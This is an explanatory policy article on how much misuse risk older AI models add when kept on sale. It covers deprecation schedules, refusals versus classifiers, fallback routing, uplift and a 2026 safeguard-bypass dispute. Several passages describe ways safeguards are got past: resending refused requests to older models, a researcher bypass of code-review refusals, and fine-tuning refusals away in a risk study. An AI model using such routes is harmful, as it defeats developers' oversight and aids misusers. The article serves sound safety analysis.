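# Net misuse risk of older AI models with weaker safeguards

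## Legacy models and the protections around them

The net misuse risk of an older AI model is the harm that people could do by deliberately misusing it and could not do if its developer withdrew it. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, release new models every few months and keep selling the old ones. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, explains its retirements by the launch of "safer and more capable models", and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the retirement schedule for Claude, uses the same phrase. If newer models are both safer and more capable, an old model is easier to misuse but less useful to a misuser, and some people conclude that old models add little risk. Judging that conclusion requires knowing how old models stay on sale and what protects them.

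A legacy model is a model that a developer still serves after releasing a newer one meant to replace it. Companies use the word a little more narrowly. OpenAI's *Deprecations* applies it to models that no longer receive updates. Anthropic has labelled Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, "Active (legacy)", meaning that customers can use it freely but should expect Anthropic to retire it at some point.

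### Endpoints, and why old models stay on them

People reach a model through an endpoint, a point of access where a particular model answers requests. The ChatGPT app is one example. Programmers use an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software send requests to another. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, rents out models from many developers through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Claude Opus 4.1*, a page of instructions for programmers, includes a sample program that sends a question to a fixed web address, along with a key that identifies the customer's account and a line of text that names the model and its version date. To use a different model on Bedrock, the programmer mostly has to change that line.

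Whether a model is still available often depends on how people access it, because a company can open or close each access route separately. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app on 13 February 2026, but developers could still use two 2024 versions through the API. OpenAI does not plan to switch those off until 14 January 2027.

Old models stay available mainly because customers have built software on them. Before a business that has tuned its requests to one model switches to the next, it has to check that the new model gives acceptable answers at an acceptable speed and cost. A program that works on Claude Opus 4.6 can also fail on its successor, because Anthropic's newer models, starting with Opus 4.7, return an error when a request changes "temperature", a setting that controls how random the answers are. Customers have little financial reason to stay on an older model. Anthropic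 has charged $5 per million tokens (the fragments of words in which models read and write) for text sent to Claude Opus 4.5 and $25 for text it returns, while the much newer Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*.

Developers retire models in stages to give customers time to switch. OpenAI has three lifecycle states. An active model has no announced retirement. A deprecated model has a shutdown date and works normally until then. After shutdown the model no longer accepts requests through the standard API, though some developers may be able to keep it by paying for dedicated capacity. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, at least three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews. For example, it announced GPT-5's retirement on 11 June 2026 and set the shutdown for 11 December. Anthropic gives at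 least 60 days' notice and has a fourth state, "legacy", between active and deprecated.

These periods matter for misuse because a deprecated model still answers requests exactly as it did before the announcement. OpenAI reserves the right to retire models sooner where safety or compliance requires it.

Resellers extend the period further because they set their own retirement dates. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its own API on 30 November 2026, but AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* lists it on Bedrock until 8 April 2027. Claude 3 Sonnet left Anthropic's API in July 2025, and AWS scheduled its last day in one Canadian data region for 27 November 2026, sixteen months later. AWS does restrict access to legacy models. New customers cannot start using them, and existing customers may lose access after 15 days without use. OpenAI similarly restricted an old version of GPT-4 to existing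 users in June 2024.

As of early December 2026, many legacy models are still available. GPT-4o is on OpenAI's API until January 2027. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, is on Anthropic's API until 22 January 2027, and Sonnet 4.5 is on Bedrock. Anthropic alone serves six successive versions of Opus, its line of large general-purpose models, and five of them are legacy models as defined above.

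Retirement doesn't always end access to a model. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024, on 5 January 2026, but kept it available to all paying subscribers of its claude.ai app and, on request, through the API. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains the exception by the model's character, which many users and researchers had grown fond of, and promises to grant API requests "liberally". Anthropic has not promised the same for other models because of the cost, which grows "roughly linearly" with the number of models served, according to its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025). But it has committed to keep the parameters of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists, and it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. If serving them gets cheaper, more old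 models could become available. Anthropic's stated reasons for retiring models are cost and the need to free up capacity for new ones, and do not include misuse.

### What stands between a misuser and harmful help

Misuse means deliberate use of a model to cause harm. Draft guidance that NIST, the US standards agency, published in January 2025 focuses on the gravest kind, deliberate misuse "to cause harm to public safety or national security". The lawsuits over GPT-4o raise a different concern, harm to the users themselves. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths*, counted nearly a dozen suits whose plaintiffs say the chatbot pushed trusting people into delusion and, in some cases, suicide. OpenAI defended one such case by citing a dead teenager's "misuse" of ChatGPT (Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*), but that argument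 is about who is to blame for a user's death and does not involve users who set out to harm others.

Safeguards are all the measures meant to stop people from getting harmful help from a model. Some are part of the model itself and others are built around it, and the difference matters a great deal for old models.

Refusal training is the one protection inside the model itself. Before release, the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests, and what it learns is stored in its parameters, the numbers that hold everything else it has learned. The refusals are therefore the same wherever the model is hosted. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, has the same ones on Bedrock as it had on Anthropic's own API. They also don't improve after training ends, so a legacy model still has the refusals it was released with, even years later. The developer could train it further, but that would produce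 a new version under a new name, and the customers who depend on the old version do so because it doesn't change.

Training can also change how much harm a model is able to help with. While training Opus 4.7, Anthropic experimented with ways of reducing its skill at cyberattacks in particular, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*. Reducing that skill lowers the model's dangerous capability, meaning how well it could help with a harmful task if it had no safeguards. Dangerous capability is best kept separate from refusals, because a model that refuses to write an attack looks the same from outside as one that cannot write it, until someone gets past the refusal.

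The developer, or whoever runs the endpoint, can change the protections around a model at any time. The most important are safety classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block the harmful ones. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, a help article from July 2026, sorts blocked requests into two groups. Work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware (software that locks up a victim's files for money), stays blocked even for users who apply for an exemption. The second group is work that defenders also do, such as exploiting a vulnerability to show that it is real. This is blocked by default, but security professionals can apply for an exemption.

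Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as revised in October 2026, an organisation applying for access must prove its identity, describe its security work and attest to its own security controls. With some exemptions, it must also let Anthropic retain its data so that staff can monitor for misuse. Anthropic can later narrow or withdraw the access. Account checks, monitoring and bans all apply to the customer and leave the model's parameters unchanged.

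Two models that Anthropic launched in June 2026 show the difference between the two kinds of protection most clearly. Claude Mythos 5 has the same capabilities as Claude Fable 5 but comes "without the safety classifiers", according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only through a restricted programme. It sells Fable 5 to the public, but requests on some sensitive topics go to the less capable Opus 4.8 instead. Someone trying to misuse these models would face very different obstacles with each, because Anthropic has put different protections around them.

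The outer layers can also change quickly. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it had built six new probes to detect harmful cybersecurity answers, but said only that it might start blocking abuse in real time. Opus 4.7 arrived in April with automatic blocking. By July the blocking covered the Opus and Sonnet lines, and by October Anthropic had reorganised access for vetted users into three tiers. In principle, a developer can add a new classifier to old and new models on the same day.

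There is little public evidence on whether developers do so. Anthropic's July article refers to "Opus and Sonnet class models" without version numbers, so it is unclear how many generations back the blocking reached. The October tiers apply to Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and later models, while organisations already in the programme keep their access to older models on their existing terms. This is a sensible way to treat customers, but it means the rules for an old model can lag behind those for a new one even when there is no technical obstacle to updating them.

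Protections also vary by endpoint. AWS lists abuse detection among the features of its Opus 4.1 endpoint, so that old model has some monitoring. But in October 2026 Anthropic noted that Bedrock did not yet support human review of automated safety flags, which Anthropic's programme for vetted users requires by default. The same Claude model can thus have a person checking suspicious activity on one endpoint and only software on another. AWS's rule against new customers on legacy models is also a partial safeguard, because a misuser who opens an account today cannot get Opus 4.1 there. The rule does not stop someone who already has an account and uses it regularly, or who has gained access to someone else's.

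A model with weak refusals can still be well protected by other safeguards. A 2024 model that gives in easily when a researcher tests it alone may be hard to misuse behind a current classifier, on an endpoint that checks its customers. A newer model with much better refusals could be easier to misuse if nobody monitors its endpoint. Tests of a bare model cover only its refusals, the one layer the developer can no longer improve, so judging the safeguards on an old endpoint also requires evidence about the other layers. Outsiders don't have that evidence for most legacy endpoints, so they can't assume either that an old model has the new protections or that it still has only the old ones.

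Suppose that in December 2026 someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers asks Anthropic's newest public model for help, and it refuses. The same account gives them access to Claude Opus 4.5, which is just over a year old, so they send the request to that model instead. A classifier might block this request too. If the older model does answer, its answer might be no better than what they could have found without it. The net misuse risk of keeping the older model available depends on how much closer it brings them to breaking in than they would have got if Anthropic had already switched it off.

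## The argument that a less capable model can do with weaker safeguards

The case for keeping Opus 4.5 on sale is that the hospital attacker, having got past a weak guard, has only reached a weak helper. In its strongest form the argument has four premises:

1. A model can add to harm only by what it can do. Safeguards only determine how much of that ability reaches a misuser.
2. The old model can do less than the new one in the domain at issue, such as biology or hacking.
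3. What the old model can do in that domain is either available elsewhere or too little to matter.
4. A misuser who wants more than that has to get it from the new model, and so has to get past the new model's stronger safeguards.

Weak refusals on the old model therefore add little to the risk of misuse.

According to this argument, an old model adds little misuse risk even if it answers every request, because a misuser gets only help that a search engine or another company's chatbot would have given them, or help too limited to make the attack succeed. On this view, better help is available only from the new model, which newer classifiers protect.

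Premise 1 is almost self-evident, as long as "what it can do" includes speed and volume as well as skill. A model that writes mediocre fraud letters still adds to the risk of misuse if it writes a hundred thousand of them overnight.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is easy to confuse with premise 2. An old model may still be able to do damage even if the new one is much better. Anthropic's October 2026 assessments of two current models are an example. Its Transparency Hub, a collection of model summaries, puts Claude Sonnet 5.5 well below Claude Opus 5.5 at helping to develop new chemical or biological weapons (Anthropic, 2026). But the Hub also treats Sonnet 5.5 as a model that could be of significant use to people with only basic technical training who want to make known weapons of these kinds. Sonnet 5.5 is clearly less capable, but still dangerous enough to need filters.

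Premise 4 can support or weaken the argument, depending on whether the new model's safeguards hold. If they fail (Amazon reported a bypass in Fable 5, for instance), a misuser has no reason to use the old model, and closing the old endpoint would achieve almost nothing. If they hold, the old model is the best Claude or GPT that a misuser can get answers from. The better the new safeguards are, the more the argument depends on premise 3.

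Anthropic, OpenAI and a European code of practice already rely on different parts of this argument.

### Sending blocked requests to an older Claude

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a fallback to Opus 4.8 for requests that its classifiers flagged as cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. The company worried about uplift, meaning help in causing serious harm that a malicious person could not have got elsewhere. It deliberately set the classifiers to block too much, but they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

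Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) applies premise 2 to biology to explain why biology requests now went to the newer Opus 5. It says Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give significant uplift to someone developing a biological weapon, while Opus 5 "cannot provide as much assistance to a malicious user".

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes how Claude reruns blocked requests on other models. Classifiers check the user's message and everything else the model is reading, including files, search results and stored memory. Claude reruns requests flagged as biology, chemistry or life sciences on Opus 5, and requests flagged as offensive cybersecurity, such as building malware, on Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The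 conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back.

Customers who reach Fable 5 through the API get no automatic switch. Unless they have set up a fallback themselves, the request just stops.

App users can also turn off the automatic switch. A blocked request then pauses the conversation, and one option Anthropic offers is to resend the message to a less capable model by hand. The hospital attacker did the same thing, but here it is an ordinary product feature. Anthropic also makes the automatic switch visible to the users it affects. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) contrasted the visible redirection of cyber and biology requests with a hidden limit on AI-development work, which Anthropic agreed to make visible after a backlash. So the argument has to hold for a misuser who knows that the stronger model refused and which model is answering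 instead.

Cyber requests skip Opus 5 because Opus 5 has cyber classifiers of its own, which pass flagged requests down again. Combining that article with Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* gives the following routes:

| Model whose classifiers block the request | Where dual-use biology goes | Where offensive cybersecurity goes |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 |
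| Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5 | No fallback | Opus 4.8 |

Opus 5 has no biology fallback, so if its safeguards block a biology request, no other model takes over. This is because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 at long research projects that could lead to significant risk. Its biology safeguards are roughly the same as those of Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 can also block cyber requests, in which case the user can edit the message and retry, or apply to the Cyber Verification Program if the work is defensive. There is also no fallback for attempts to extract the hidden reasoning of Opus 5 or 5.5, which a competitor could use to train a rival model.

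Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 have both been legacy models since Opus 5.5 arrived in September 2026, so Anthropic is choosing to send some of the most sensitive requests it receives to legacy models. That choice depends on premise 2 holding in each domain separately, which is why biology and cyber requests can go to different models. It also depends on premise 4, because the switch matters only if Fable 5's classifiers hold. Premise 3 is needed only for whatever the fallback model's own safeguards let through.

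When Fable 5 launched, every fallback went to Opus 4.8, which let outside testers roughly measure the gap that premise 2 describes. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, collected their results. Vals AI, a testing company, found that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 55.56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. When Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, it recovered nearly all of the lost score, raising the result to 93.18%, the second highest of any model.

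The models were further apart on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% in the same software. The two models' tasks were not identical and none of these tests involves weapons, so the results are only loose evidence about misuse. They do fit Anthropic's view that the difference lies in long projects. A misuser who needs a few good answers to hard questions might find the older model almost as useful as the new one.

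The fallback also supports the numbered argument less than it first appears to, because the models that receive the blocked requests have safeguards too. Anthropic describes Opus as having "strong safeguards of its own". In biology, Fable 5's classifier is broad and catches most dual-use work, while Opus 5's filter is narrower and is meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Fable 5's classifier might block a virologist's question that Opus 5's filter allows, but both should block a request for help with a weapon.

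Anthropic has therefore judged that Opus 5 is safe enough for dual-use biology while its own filter is running. That judgment doesn't cover Opus 5 without the filter, and the filter's existence suggests that Anthropic thinks the model would be unsafe without it.

This judgement doesn't apply to an old model without such protections. In June 2026, Anthropic was sending Fable 5's blocked cyber requests to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.6, then only four months old, had no safeguards that blocked cyber requests, as Anthropic noted beside a chart comparing how well its models resisted jailbreaks. Being older than Opus 4.8 doesn't make Opus 4.6 safe to use for the same requests.

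### OpenAI's rerouting of cyber requests

OpenAI has used a similar design for cybersecurity. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, which grades dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors look for suspicious activity and route high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a "less cyber-capable" model. Users who lose access to GPT-5.3-Codex this way can regain it by joining Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which individuals verify their identity.

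Like Anthropic's fallback, this argument depends on premises 2 and 4. It also gives a reason to believe premise 3. If GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High, then OpenAI judged that GPT-5.2 fell below that threshold and would help too little with an attack to need the additional safeguards. The strength of this reason depends on whether the threshold is in the right place.

The GPT-5.6 arrangement that OpenAI described in June 2026 comes closer to the numbered argument. OpenAI ran an additional automated check on some cyber and biology requests to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, which could slow the answer. When that happened, the user might see an offer to retry the request on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model without the additional check. Luna still has OpenAI's other safeguards, and the company warns that switching models does not get around its usage policies.

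Luna is less capable than Sol and Terra and openly has one fewer layer of protection, though it is from the same generation and so is not a legacy model. The missing check would matter most for accounts that had already raised suspicion. After a high volume of risky requests, OpenAI could temporarily run the check on everything the account sent to Sol and Terra, but the account holder could avoid it by switching to Luna. OpenAI has to believe that Luna's remaining safeguards are enough for what Luna can do, which is premise 3 except that some protection remains. OpenAI's help article includes no test results to support this belief.

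### Safeguard levels that follow capability

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to measuring its models' dangerous capabilities and matching protections to them. In 2025 the policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 requires stronger protection than ASL-2 against theft of the model and against misuse by people who want help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 at ASL-3 in September 2025 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 at ASL-2 a few weeks later.

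Haiku 4.5 is a clear example of a less capable model deliberately given weaker safeguards. The decision depends on premise 1 and the second half of premise 3, that the model's help is too little to matter. It doesn't depend on premise 2, because the levels are based on a fixed capability threshold. A small model above that threshold would need ASL-3 safeguards even if it were far less capable than the largest model.

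By October 2026, even small models had become capable enough to need stronger safeguards. Anthropic's summaries now sort models by two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. CB-2 concerns developing new ones, which is much harder. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and even Haiku 5.5, its fastest small model, as meeting CB-1 but not CB-2. Haiku 5.5 comes with the same automated filters against weapons requests that Anthropic used for Opus 5. Anthropic had released Haiku 5.5's predecessor a year earlier at the lower safeguard level, without these filters.

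Capability still affects which safeguards a model gets above that line. Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards that also restrict biology research that could be used for good or harm, while the two smaller models have only the narrower filters. Sonnet 5.5 scored close to Opus 5.5 on three automated tests related to CB-1, but it struggled with longer, open-ended research. Anthropic bases its case for giving Sonnet 5.5 lighter protection than Opus 5.5 on that second finding.

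Less capable models also get less testing. Because Haiku 5.5 was not among the most capable models, Anthropic ran only automated tests of its weapons-related abilities and skipped those with human experts and participants. This saves effort where the risk is probably lower, but it also means developers tend to have the least evidence about the models for which they rely most on premise 3.

### A model tested with its refusals trained away

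The most direct way to check premise 3 is to remove a model's refusals and test what it can do. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Gpt-oss is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own computers. OpenAI cannot screen their requests or stop them from training the refusals away. The risk estimate therefore leaves out classifiers and account checks and depends only on the model's capability.

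Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, considered an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars of computing time but couldn't build a model like OpenAI's gpt-oss from scratch. They trained the larger version of gpt-oss further until it refused close to 0% of unsafe requests, without losing general ability. Then they trained it to be as capable as possible at biology, with a web browser, and separately at hacking exercises. They compared the results with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its High level, and with open-weight models from other companies.

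The release version of gpt-oss scored zero on a test of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. After extra training to remove the refusals, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. Testing only the release version would have badly underestimated the model's capability, which is why the refusals were removed first.

The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on a biology test of practical laboratory know-how and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. It was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. On four other tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 when both had a browser.

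The hacking results were weaker, and the altered model scored below o3 on every test. In five simulated computer networks, where a model has to chain several steps into an attack, no model succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need about 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of professional-level hacking exercises. A well-funded group searching for flaws in published code might tolerate that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

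OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability to what was already available, and published the model. That conclusion relies on premise 1 and both halves of premise 3, because similar help was available from other open-weight models and the absolute level was below High. The comparison with o3 is a form of premise 2. The test assumes the attacker has already defeated the safeguards, so it doesn't use premise 4. A developer who ran the same test on a legacy model would learn whether it would be safe without its refusals, which the fallback designs can't show.

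Wallace and colleagues cautioned that most of their tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks and that some margins of error were several points wide. They also noted that they had not retrained the rival models in the same way as gpt-oss, so they probably understated what those models could do. That error would make gpt-oss look like a bigger step than it was, so correcting it would strengthen their conclusion.

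Their most important warning is that if each developer only asks whether its new model is much riskier than those already released, a series of releases could raise capability to a dangerous level without any single release looking like a big step. They recommended judging absolute risk as well. The same problem can arise with old models, since a developer selling six generations could find that withdrawing any one of them changes little while the other five are still available.

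### The "similarly safe or safer" test in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act contains a more careful version of the argument, putting extra duties on developers of the most advanced models. A voluntary code, published on 10 July 2025, gives these developers one way to show that they comply. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission could begin enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

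The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lets a developer treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" by comparing it with a "safe reference model". The comparison covers one kind of risk at a time, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and has three conditions. The developer must not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the risk to come about. The model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or small gains that don't materially raise the risk. And the two models must have no known differences, including in their "safety mitigations", that could foreseeably and materially increase the risk.

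The developer of a model that passes doesn't have to publish a summary of its safety report or bring in independent evaluators for that risk. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, gave the example of a developer that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, demonstrates that Opus is safe, and applies similar mitigations to Sonnet.

The important part of that example is that the mitigations are similar. The test keeps premises 1 and 2 of the numbered argument but replaces premise 3 with this condition. A model that is no more capable than a safe one and has equally good safeguards should be no more dangerous, even if its help would be dangerous without those safeguards. A less capable model with weaker safeguards can pass only if the weakness doesn't materially raise the risk. To show that, the developer has to return to premise 3 and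 establish what the model could do for someone misusing it.

The benchmark condition needs the same precaution as the gpt-oss test, because a comparison of scores reflects capability only if the testers have dealt with refusals first.

A model that was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 can serve as a safe reference without having gone through the Code's full risk assessment, so a new model could be compared with one from 2024. The developer must know enough about the older model, which the Code assumes if the developer made it, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think the risk unacceptable. If the older model later loses its status as a safe reference, the developer has six months to find another or put the newer model through the full assessment.

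A developer could also reverse the comparison and ask whether a legacy model is as safe as its fully assessed successor. The legacy model would easily pass on benchmark scores. But if only the successor has a classifier, the developer has to judge whether that difference in safeguards matters. It clearly would matter if the legacy model could already help a novice make a known weapon.

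## Uplift: what a model adds to what a misuser already has

An old model that could help a novice make a known weapon clearly has a dangerous capability, but premise 3 of the numbered argument depends on how much better the novice would do with the model than without it. Researchers call this difference uplift. To measure it, they must specify who the misuser is, what the misuser is trying to do, and what resources the misuser already has. Those resources are the baseline, which can include search engines, textbooks, hacking software and other AI models.

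For a given person, task and baseline:

uplift = P(success with the baseline plus the model) − P(success with the baseline alone)

P is the probability that the person succeeds within a set time. Some researchers divide the two probabilities instead of subtracting them, and report, for example, that a model makes success 1.4 times as likely. The two measures can give very different impressions. A model that raises someone's chances from one in a million to four in a million quadruples them but leaves them close to zero. On an easy task the ratio can't get very large, because someone who already succeeds 55% of the time can improve by a factor of at most about 1.8.

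Unlike capability, uplift depends on the person, the task and the baseline as well as the model. Premise 1 therefore holds in a limited form. Capability limits how much help a model can add, but even a very capable model adds nothing for someone who already has an equally good one, while a mediocre model can add a lot for someone with no alternative.

Who is using the model matters most when a task needs judgment. Suppose a model lists ten possible flaws in a program and only two are real. A security expert can pick out the two, but a novice may waste a week on the other eight. Anthropic's draft system for rating jailbreaks, published in July 2026, lowers the score when an attacker would need expert knowledge to sort good answers from bad. The top score goes to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or greatly speed up experts. A model that experts find useless could still help a novice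 a great deal, so a claim of "no uplift" is incomplete unless it specifies the type of user.

### Uplift over what?

Developers and researchers often disagree about uplift only because they use different baselines. Suppose the hospital attacker has a 2% chance of success with the internet and no AI. Adding Claude Opus 4.5 raises the chance to 5%. With the internet and every other available model, the chance is 6%, and adding Opus 4.5 raises it to 6.2%. In this invented example, Opus 4.5 has an uplift of 3 percentage points over the internet alone, but only 0.2 points when the other models are also available.

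The smaller figure is the right one for deciding whether to close the Opus 4.5 endpoint, because the other models would still be available. But it would be misleading as a measure of how much AI has helped the attacker. Together, the models have raised the chance of success from 2% to 6.2%, though withdrawing this one would barely change that.

Both baselines are in use. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared people using AI with people who had only the internet. Anthropic defended Fable 5 in June 2026 by arguing that the reported jailbreaks gave "no Mythos-specific uplift", meaning nothing that depended on the abilities of its strongest models (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). Because the baselines differ, a researcher could find large uplift and a developer could find none when testing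 the same model.

Anthropic has built the second baseline into Fable 5's safeguards. Its classifiers are meant to block the model from finding software flaws that "other widely available models" cannot easily find. Anthropic treats flaws that other models or tools can already find as low risk, reasoning that defenders also need to find and repair them. It blocks ransomware and the automatic writing of exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) regardless of what other models can do. Where the comparison does apply, the abilities of models already on sale, including old ones, affect what Anthropic allows its next model to do.

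The baseline also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, when no other tool or model could, Anthropic's system would have rated the jailbreak as serious. A jailbreak that produces the same output today gets the lowest possible rating, because Log4Shell is well known and every scanner detects it.

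An old model's parameters don't change, so its uplift can fall just because public tools improve. This is the best reason to expect premise 3 to become truer as a model ages. How fast this happens depends on the person. A scanner that detects Log4Shell is part of an expert's baseline, but it isn't really available to a novice who has never heard of scanners. That novice might still learn something from a chatbot that explains the flaw.

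The baseline can also shrink. When newer models get strong classifiers, a misuser gets less help from those models, so an old model without classifiers adds more than it did before.

### The Fable 5 bypass

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how much a model adds to what a misuser already has, and the dispute took Anthropic's two strongest models off the market for almost three weeks.

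Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and resells its models, was testing Fable 5 when its researchers found a way around some of the cyber safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic promptly, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the workaround to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading companies' models. At least five other companies also contacted the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

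On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the extension of export controls to AI models unprecedented. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. The order didn't apply to the older Claude models.

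Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explained that the researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems. The researchers got past that refusal and, through several manual steps, turned the model's output into scripts that test whether a repair works. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work and thought Anthropic couldn't block it without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

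Anthropic then gave other models the same problems. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce that demonstration, including the small Haiku 4.5. In its statement on the night of the order, Anthropic said that other public models could find the flaws without any bypass.

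#### The government's case

Administration officials rejected all of this at the time. Herrera and Nolan reported that officials believed the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. According to a Politico account relayed by IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, officials felt they had "proof" and described export controls as a last resort. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, claimed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the jailbreak as minor and refused to fix it.

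One official told Axios that the order singled out Anthropic because other models did not pass the bar Mythos had set, so the administration didn't regard them as national security threats. This suggests that officials were judging the capability behind the safeguards, while Anthropic was judging the output that got through. Fable 5 has the same abilities as Mythos 5, so a gap in its safeguards might be worrying even if only trivial help has come through so far. But a narrow gap is poor evidence of a wide one. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and a bypass that gets help with repairing code won't necessarily get help with breaking into a hospital's network.

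The order may also have had other causes. The White House suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 would not address that worry, which concerned the full Mythos model. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global (2026)). No results from that evaluation appear to be public.

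The government also rejected Anthropic's first attempts at a fix, which the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, and the National Security Agency found inadequate, according to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

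#### What the older models' results mean

If Anthropic's tests are right, the Fable 5 bypass gave a misuser almost no uplift over other models, because Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 could have found the same flaws. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a large financial stake in the outcome, but Moussouris's description of the task makes the result easy to believe.

The same tests also show that older and cheaper models already had the ability that led officials to force a product off the market. Techzine, a technology news site, drew this conclusion about Kimi K2.7, arguing that people had been able to use AI to hunt for such flaws for months. If the officials were right about the danger, they had left five other Claude models on sale that posed the same danger. If Moussouris was right, the ability mostly helped defenders in all of these models, and the episode reveals little about how much an old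 model would add to a serious attack.

Anthropic also gave less evidence about finding flaws than about the exploit demonstration. It named only three models that could find them, all strong at the time, and Haiku 4.5 was not among them. An old model may be able to show how to exploit a flaw that somebody has pointed out but not find one itself.

Five of the eight models that Anthropic named as reproducing the demonstration were its own, and it can't justify selling each of them by pointing to the others. The baseline for the five together is what OpenAI, Moonshot AI and others offer. Using that baseline doesn't change the conclusion here, because GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could also do the task. For a more dangerous task, a developer would have to check whether other companies' models could do it too.

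### What trials have measured

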